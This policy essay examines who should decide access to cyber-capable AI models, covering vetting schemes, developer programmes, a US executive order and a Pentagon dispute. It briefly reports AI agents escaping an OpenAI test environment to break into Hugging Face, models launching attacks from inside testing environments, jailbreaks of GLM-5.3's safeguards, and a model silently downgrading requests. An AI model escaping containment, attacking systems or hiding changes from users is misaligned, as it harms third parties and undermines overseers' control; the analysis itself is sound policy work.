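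There is little sign that open-weight developers are much further behind in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks. In that evaluation, the model refused none of the hazardous tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

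### How long a gate stays useful

Once anyone can download an equally capable model, denying a hospital access to a restricted one protects very few people. Access restrictions therefore remain useful for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index that combines several tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for the open-weight model GLM-5.3, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April, and 165 for Mythos Preview, also from April. They advise caution because some scores rest on only a few tests.

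Other groups used different methods and got similar answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on long attacks against simulated networks it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from Moonshot, whose weights were published in November, had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, a gap of about five months.

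Even a short review would use up a significant part of a six- or seven-month lead. The June executive order allows the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release, which is about a seventh to a sixth of the lead. A 90-day review would use up between two-fifths and half of it. These figures assume that rivals keep working at full speed during the review. If they learn partly by training on the released model's answers, a later release slows them down too, and the review uses up less of the lead.

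Defenders lose a month if only government testers have the model during those 30 days. If trusted partners have access, they can start repairs on the first day while ordinary customers wait.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concluded that it is already too late to keep such skills among well-meaning users. That is probably right for skills at the level of Mythos Preview, but closed models have since improved, and by October the best of them scored 171 on Epoch AI's index. An authority could lift the restrictions on each model after half a year and still always be restricting a newer one. The same trusted partners would then permanently be half a year ahead of everyone else, which is a stronger reason to worry about concentrated power than any single restriction is. Regularly reopening the list of partners would help.

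An open-weight developer can also restrict access, but only until it publishes the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for a competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

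### Use before release

Restrictions on release do not cover what a developer does with a model before releasing it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so no decision about customers could have prevented the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

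Longer reviews may even add to this risk, because the developer holds a finished model for longer and tests it more. Outside testers face the same risk. Leicht writes that Anthropic's systems have launched cyberattacks from inside AISI's testing environments.

To cover internal use, an authority would have to apply its threshold when a developer starts to use a model heavily, well before release. It could then require isolated test systems, logs, and a named person with the power and duty to stop a test. But the authority has to know that the model exists, and severe restrictions give developers a reason to keep quiet unless the law requires disclosure. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that without such a requirement, executives who remember the June crackdown might hesitate to tell the government about a dangerous new capability.

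### Whom to admit

Refusing an honest user can hinder the defence against an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face was defending itself against the agents, the safeguards on a closed model got in the way of its response team, which ended up using an open model from Z.ai instead. Organisations that respond to attacks need approval in advance, because an attack can be over before anyone has read an application.

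Most admission schemes begin with an identity check, which ties each account to a real person or organisation. Someone is then answerable for the account's use, and a banned user can't easily return under a new name. But an identity check reveals little about intentions, and anyone who steals a password also gets the approved identity. Applicants should therefore have to show that they protect their accounts.

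Requiring proof of need narrows access further. The applicant names the systems it wants to examine and shows that it runs or maintains them. A bank can show this with a contract. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software may have no company behind her, but she can show that she has the right to approve changes to its code. "We do security research" is much weaker evidence, because it would cover any target. The developer can also compare a specific statement of need with the account's later activity.

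Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access: limited models that anyone may use anonymously for learning, more capable models for registered researchers and businesses, and the strongest models only for vetted organisations, whose use is fully logged and whose access can be withdrawn. An applicant who doesn't qualify for one tier can still use the tier below. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Governments vet laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens in a similar way.

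Users need to know which tier they are in. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model silently passed some requests to an older model because they seemed to involve distillation, which is training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. When researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after launch. Someone who doesn't know about a restriction can't appeal against it, and may trust an answer that is worse than they realise.

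Developers can log how a model is used to spot misuse, and revoke access in response. But the logs of a model used for security work contain many unrepaired flaws in other people's systems, which makes them worth stealing. An authority should limit who can read them and how long the developer keeps them. Revocation also needs stated grounds, because a hospital that loses access halfway through repairing its systems can be worse off than if it had never had access.

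Small defenders are at a disadvantage at every step because they have nobody whose job is to fill in forms, and reviewers are less likely to have heard of them. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai, in promoting GLM-5.3, argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the problem is real. Criteria about conduct, such as separate accounts for each user, are fairer to small applicants than proxies for size, such as annual revenue or a formal security certificate.

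### An invented case: vetting 20,000 applicants

Suppose 20,000 organisations apply for a restricted model and 20 of them are malicious. The vetting is good, rejecting 90% of the malicious applicants and only 2% of the honest ones.

| | Applied | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Honest | 19,980 | about 400 | about 19,580 |

About 96% of the roughly 418 rejected applicants are honest. Honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly rejecting a small share of them produces far more rejections than correctly rejecting most of the malicious ones. A rejection is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. An authority that treated rejected applicants as malicious, for example by passing their names to other developers, would be wrong about 22 times for each time it was right.

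Stricter vetting turns away many more honest applicants. A procedure that caught 95% of malicious applicants but rejected 5% of honest ones would stop one more attacker and turn away about 600 more defenders.

The average can also hide unfairness. Suppose 4,000 of the honest applicants are small organisations, and the vetting rejects 8% of them but only 0.5% of the rest. It still rejects about 400 honest applicants in total, but 320 of them are small organisations. The authority has to publish error rates by type of applicant for anyone to notice the difference.

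Appeals are necessary because so many rejections are mistaken, but they carry some risk. If all 418 appeal and the reviewers judge nine in ten correctly, they let in about 360 honest applicants and about two malicious ones, which doubles the number of attackers with access. Roughly one in 200 successful appellants would be malicious, compared with one in 10,000 of those admitted at first. It makes sense to ask for new evidence on appeal, such as proof that the applicant maintains the software in question, and to start successful appellants on a lower tier.

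The developer has to keep monitoring accounts after admission, because two malicious users got in without any appeal and honest accounts can later be taken over. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts would raise about 196 false alarms while looking for two attackers. Closing every flagged account would shut out those honest organisations, about half as many as the vetting had already rejected. A better first response is to restrict a flagged account to its declared systems for a few hours while a person reads the logs.

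How much screening errors matter depends on how much harm one attacker can do. If 20 malicious applicants each have an independent 10% chance of being admitted, the chance of rejecting all of them is only about 12%. For a model that finds software flaws, an authority might accept that risk and rely on monitoring to limit the damage. It could not accept the same risk for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, so it would have to admit far fewer applicants, or have the developer's own staff run the work and hand over only the results.

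## Leaving the decision with the developer

At first, only the developer can run this vetting, because it holds the weights and few outsiders know what the model can do. Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of a developer making access decisions largely on its own.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic justified restricting the model by pointing to the flaws the model had already found. Besides the one in OpenBSD, it had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The model had also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Anthropic said the model found nearly all the flaws without human steering.

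The company picked 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also picked more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which partners would pay, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. It explained in general terms why the partners mattered but set out no admission criteria.

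In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and this time it explained its choices. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements. This is a defensible way to ration a scarce tool, though the invented network of eleven hospitals would not have come close to qualifying. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and had so far admitted about 200.

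Some partners made repairs quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Palo Alto Networks put over five times the usual number of patches into a release. Repairs were much slower where Anthropic scanned open-source code itself and sent reports to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic said that by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws and the maintainers had patched 75, but that most were still within the usual 90 days for a repair. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The company's dashboard that day showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, according to a post on an open-source security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

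Outsiders had trouble checking such figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld details and asked for trust (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic's reason was that details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers. For many flaws it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a text that lets the company prove later that it had written the text by that date, but a hash can't show whether the flaw is real. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 421 on its dashboard. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in the subject,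 but Anthropic published both sets of mismatched numbers.

The restriction also failed on its first day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location using information hackers had taken from another company. They reportedly carried out no attacks but still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, the security chief of another firm, said thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. An authority that gives fifty organisations access has to plan for access by all their employees and contractors.

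### OpenAI's trusted-access schemes

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would admit far more people. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company called it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to open its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, using objective criteria such as identity checks. It was more cautious with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, and at first gave it only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Wider access was probably less risky for OpenAI because GPT-5.4 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, judging by Epoch AI's index.

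How a model responds to a request depends on the user's access level. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for working exploit code for a published flaw. The standard model refuses, while the version for verified defenders writes the code but refuses to run it against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is meant for work such as authorised break-in tests, will do that.

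CyberScoop reported that in May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a security initiative built on these three levels. By late November, Daybreak had two levels of approval. Individuals can apply for Blue, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking patches, but only organisations can get Red, which covers authorised attack tests. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest general models only under Red, and GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval. OpenAI says a purchase does not guarantee access, and it also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion leaves much more to OpenAI's judgement than an identity check does.

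Anthropic, meanwhile, was moving towards wider access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that give customers the model's results without giving them access to the model itself. Customers submit their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask for an exploit. In October the company opened three tiers of direct access and published the evidence it wants for each. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a target of two days for a decision on the lowest tier and two weeks on the middle one. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can offer other proof, including staff certificates and a client reference.

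These are improvements on April, when an applicant could not have known what to send. But Anthropic still makes the final decision. Someone it turns down can apply again after seven days, but to the same company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Who inside the company can refuse a release

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance how test results should affect decisions about a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers use them to specify capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training to build a biological weapon. The developer then tests each new model for those capabilities. If it finds one, staff must show that the safeguards are strong enough before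 the developer releases the model.

The final decision usually belongs to senior executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Wang describes it, combines capability thresholds and risk reports with executive approval and, in some cases, external review. Most of the people who can refuse a release are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. They can also change the rules. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

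Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most developers, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would let the evaluators see more but would not give them a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decisions to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. They also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than how many releases were stopped. People with the formal power to stop something may also not use it, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test behind the Hugging Face break-in continue.

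### The case for developer control and the case against

The developer learns of a dangerous capability first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It can act within days, whereas a legislature needs months. It can also retrain the model, add classifiers or close an account itself, while a government can order these steps but would need the developer's engineers to carry them out.

These advantages show that the developer must take part in the decision, but not that it should make it. A regulator could require early notice and borrow the developer's engineers. The argument from speed is harder to answer, because no regulator was ready to act in April.

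The most basic objection is that nobody gave developers a mandate to make this decision, and their commercial interests make the problem worse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners of Project Glasswing, sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google are also major investors in the company. Any sensible authority would also have admitted these three, because they run so much of the world's computing. But without a list of the organisations that Anthropic considered and didn't choose, outsiders can't tell whether business ties affected the selection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though his company competes with Anthropic.

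Commercial pressure can also push a developer to release too early. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs paying customers, and it loses revenue every month it withholds a model.

Developers also have no agreed criteria for granting access. Anthropic may approve a defender whom OpenAI turns down, so having several developers offers some protection against one company's mistakes. But attackers can also try several developers, and they only need access from the most lenient one with a strong enough model.

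Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that Anthropic's choice to withhold Mythos Preview seems reasonable, but that no regulator could have required it, and another developer with the same capabilities might release them widely. The laws in California and New York require developers to disclose information about their models but do not allow regulators to halt a release. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch of Project Glasswing that an independent body including companies and governments might be best placed to run the work in the medium term.

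As a middle position, Wang would leave a model's actions in ordinary use to the organisation that answers for them, but would still let a developer hold back a model with a dangerous capability, because some customers could not detect the danger in time. Wang compared official frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and found none that gives developers sole authority over a model's actions in ordinary use.

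The developer would then have something like an emergency veto. This would justify Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public, but it does little to justify the choice of partners, because a veto applies to everyone equally while a partner list gives some organisations an advantage. The veto is also hard to confine to emergencies. Fable 5's classifiers check every request, so a safeguard against dangerous hacking also affects what a hospital's programmers can do in their routine work. An emergency veto should at least expire unless someone other than the developer renews it.

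### The precedent of Asilomar

Defenders of self-restraint by experts often cite the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, because nobody knew whether the new organisms might spread disease. No law required scientists to stop, but they generally did. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also agreed that some experiments were still too dangerous to do.

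Critics objected that the public was absent. A few lawyers and some journalists attended, but the organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and that they were making public policy in private.

The reply is that the conference gave officials a basis for formal rules. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on a laboratory planned at Harvard, had a board of citizens study the risks, and passed its own ordinance in 1977. But private companies followed the federal rules only voluntarily, and Congress never passed any of the bills it considered to extend the rules to them.

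That gap matters for AI because the strongest models come from private companies. The biologists had a public funder that could make their recommendations a condition of its grants, and AI developers have no equivalent. The biologists also stopped their own experiments, whereas Anthropic restricted other people's use of Mythos Preview but kept using it. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for a short pause that all developers observe than for one company deciding who gets access.

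### Agreements among developers

Developers could address the worry about the next company by making a binding agreement with each other. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement, reported by The Decoder, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally and that the tools to coordinate don't yet exist. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that any developer could responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

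Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. They would apply to building models, which comes before deciding who may use them.

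Such a limit needs a measure, and Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gave it one in four would have a perplexity of 4. The limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and each company would promise not to go below it until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

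OpenAI published its own figures to start the process. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure because it also reflects improvements that let a developer do more with the same computing power.

Anthropic answered on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also lists three drawbacks of using loss as the measure. The first is that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more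 capable o3 model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

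In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov considers it far from certain that the same holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress, which would still give defenders and regulators more time.

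An agreement would also need checks and some penalty for leaving it. Competition law is another obstacle, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that an association of engineers could not defend a ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety. Companies that each adopt a limit separately may run less legal risk, but each can also drop its limit. Anthropic has taken some steps alone, which its rivals have no obligation to match. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

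### How developer control fails

A developer can keep its framework and application forms long after they have stopped constraining it. This tends to show when someone compares what the company does with what it wrote earlier. If it loosens a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, outsiders should ask why, even if the change looks sensible. It is also a bad sign if internal challenges never change a decision.

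Unexplained exceptions suggest that the real criteria differ from the published ones. OpenAI notes that some individuals may have Daybreak Red "as an exception", although individuals can't apply for it. There may be good reasons, such as earlier research for the company, but an applicant who doesn't know them can't tell whether an exception was justified or a favour. Out-of-date records make problems like this harder to notice. When Garrity examined Anthropic's vulnerability ledger, the company had updated it only twice, in bulk, so its dates did not show when the public could first have seen each finding.

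Any access scheme with thousands of users will have leaks, so the time a developer takes to close a leak is a better sign of failure than the leak itself. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview kept it for at least two weeks. A developer can also lose control through no fault of its own when a competitor publishes a similar model, so an authority judging the developer should watch its competitors too.

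Control over access can also pass from the developer to someone else without applicants knowing. Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier "in collaboration with the US government". A rejected organisation may not know whether the company or the government objected, or whom to ask for reasons.

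## Giving the decision to the president and security agencies

Before 2026, the US government had a much smaller role than reviewing a developer's applicants. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under earlier agreements, the National Institute of Standards and Technology could receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. Over about six weeks in June and July, the government moved most of the way from testing models to choosing their users.

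### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design the pre-release review.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in a cyberattack. The Director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share test results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn how its model did without learning the threshold.

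A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If officials used all 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for another 60, the public would get the model after 90 days, which the order allows.

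The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order states that early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it contains no criteria for admitting partners and no rule for settling disagreements between the developer and the government. Another section directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The hypothetical network of eleven hospitals might have found that section useful, but couldn't have enforced it.

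The last clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Under a general clause, the order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. So developers don't have to take part, but those that do can't sue if officials are still testing after 30 days.

The Congressional Research Service found several gaps. The order doesn't define "covered model", and agencies have to pay for the work out of existing funds. If a major developer declines to take part, its models won't be reviewed. Developers that do take part may face probing questions about training data and model design, and storing their answers in federal systems could attract attackers.

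### GPT-5.6, the partner lists and the framework

The government's first big request came five weeks before the process was due to be ready. OpenAI had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities before they asked it to limit the 26 June launch. It also gave them the names of its initial partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman announcing this as "bad news" and saying the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the federal government, which went further than OpenAI's own wording.

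The public waited 13 days, until 9 July. The wait was short, but it doesn't correspond to any step in the order. Section 3 covers government testing and the joint choice of partners, but it has no stage at which officials clear a model for everyone else. Axios reported a "green light" on 8 July, which a White House official denied giving. The order doesn't mention a power to give one.

A week later, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC story based on two unnamed people. They said the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now also needed government approval, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true if a company is free to stay out of the programme but, once in it, can't admit a partner the government rejects. They are harder to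 reconcile with the White House official's statement earlier in July that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. Anthropic's description of its top tier, published in the autumn, gives CNBC's account some support.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished, but did not release the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, DIGITIMES). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

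On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from top technology companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor reporting that smaller and open-source developers were mostly not invited to such previews. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. A month later Conner listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. By early December there was no sign that the White House had published it.

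Most of what outsiders know about the plan's contents comes from people who spoke anonymously. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three of them, who said that the vetting would concentrate on the top American models and would not apply to open-weight ones. The exemption makes little difference to Chinese developers, who have no reason to seek the US government's goodwill. But if an American company trained an open-weight model above the NSA's threshold, the exemption as reported would leave unvetted the one kind of release that officials could not later correct.

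### The case for executive control

Security agencies have information that developers lack and that is needed to estimate how much harm a release would add. A developer can measure how well its model breaks into a test network, but an intelligence agency may know which foreign groups are attacking power companies, how skilled they are, and whether they already have a comparable tool.

The executive can also act quickly. The agencies finished their framework by their 60-day deadline, while Congress had passed no law on the subject. If a developer finds that its model can take over a widely used operating system, officials can call the company and the operators of critical infrastructure the same day.

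Another argument is that the government is responsible for defending the country if someone misuses a model, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), made a version of this argument about military use in February, when he said "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Some critics of the administration accept part of the case. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the president may need the power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model.

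The argument from secret intelligence is the strongest of these, but it mainly supports having security agencies test models and advise on them. A regulator could receive a secret briefing and still make the decision itself. The need for speed justifies a power to act first, for a few days or weeks, until someone else can review the decision. Although a president has a far better democratic mandate than a developer, voters judge presidents on wars, prices and much else, and they can't hold a president to account for refusing a hospital access to an AI model if nobody told them about it.

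The NSA helps to protect American systems, but it also collects intelligence by breaking into foreign ones, and unrepaired flaws can help it do that. The order could give it up to 30 days with a new model before any hospital or bank gets access. The order asks for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model during that time, but those limits are not public. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA therefore wants to use the models that cross the threshold it sets, which is a reason to have someone else check its judgement.

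### Secrecy, favours and large companies

Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. They could then plan for one without seeing the test questions. The White House could also publish how long each stage may take, who decides and what a partner has to show, none of which would help an attacker.

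Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses the Democrats, or who delays one company's release while letting through a rival in which his family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the think tank offers no evidence that anything like them has happened, but it argues that the public might never find out if it did. A published list of partners, with the reason for admitting each, would make such favours much riskier.

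The advantage to large companies is easier to show. A developer that has seen the framework can schedule its tests, hire people with the right security clearances and time its launch around the review. A developer that hasn't seen it may learn close to launch that the NSA considers its model covered. For a small company with six months of money left, an unexpected two-month review would use up a third of that time, while a large company would barely notice the delay. The reported exemption spares open-weight developers most of this, so the disadvantage falls mainly on small companies that sell hosted models.

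Unclear rules also make investment riskier. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone intervened in single companies. Stratfor warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American developers and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A two-week delay to one model is weak evidence for so large an effect, though the warning would be more plausible if reviews grew longer.

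### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious worry is that officials who can delay a product could use that power to retaliate against a company over something else. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned military contracts and began before Mythos Preview was made public, but it is still the best evidence on whether this administration would misuse security powers against a developer.

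The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's dealings with Anthropic in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared it for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance that AI makes possible.

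On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

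In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misapplied the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The reasons given in it included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and the risk of hidden access to deployed models. The government later backed away from the claim about hidden access, and it did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not alter or shut down a model on Pentagon systems.

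The government also argued that any large AI model is difficult to understand. Its lawyers called such models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin answered that this is equally true of other companies' models. She also pointed out that the day after the designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." By April, agencies were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, although they had called the company an unacceptable risk.

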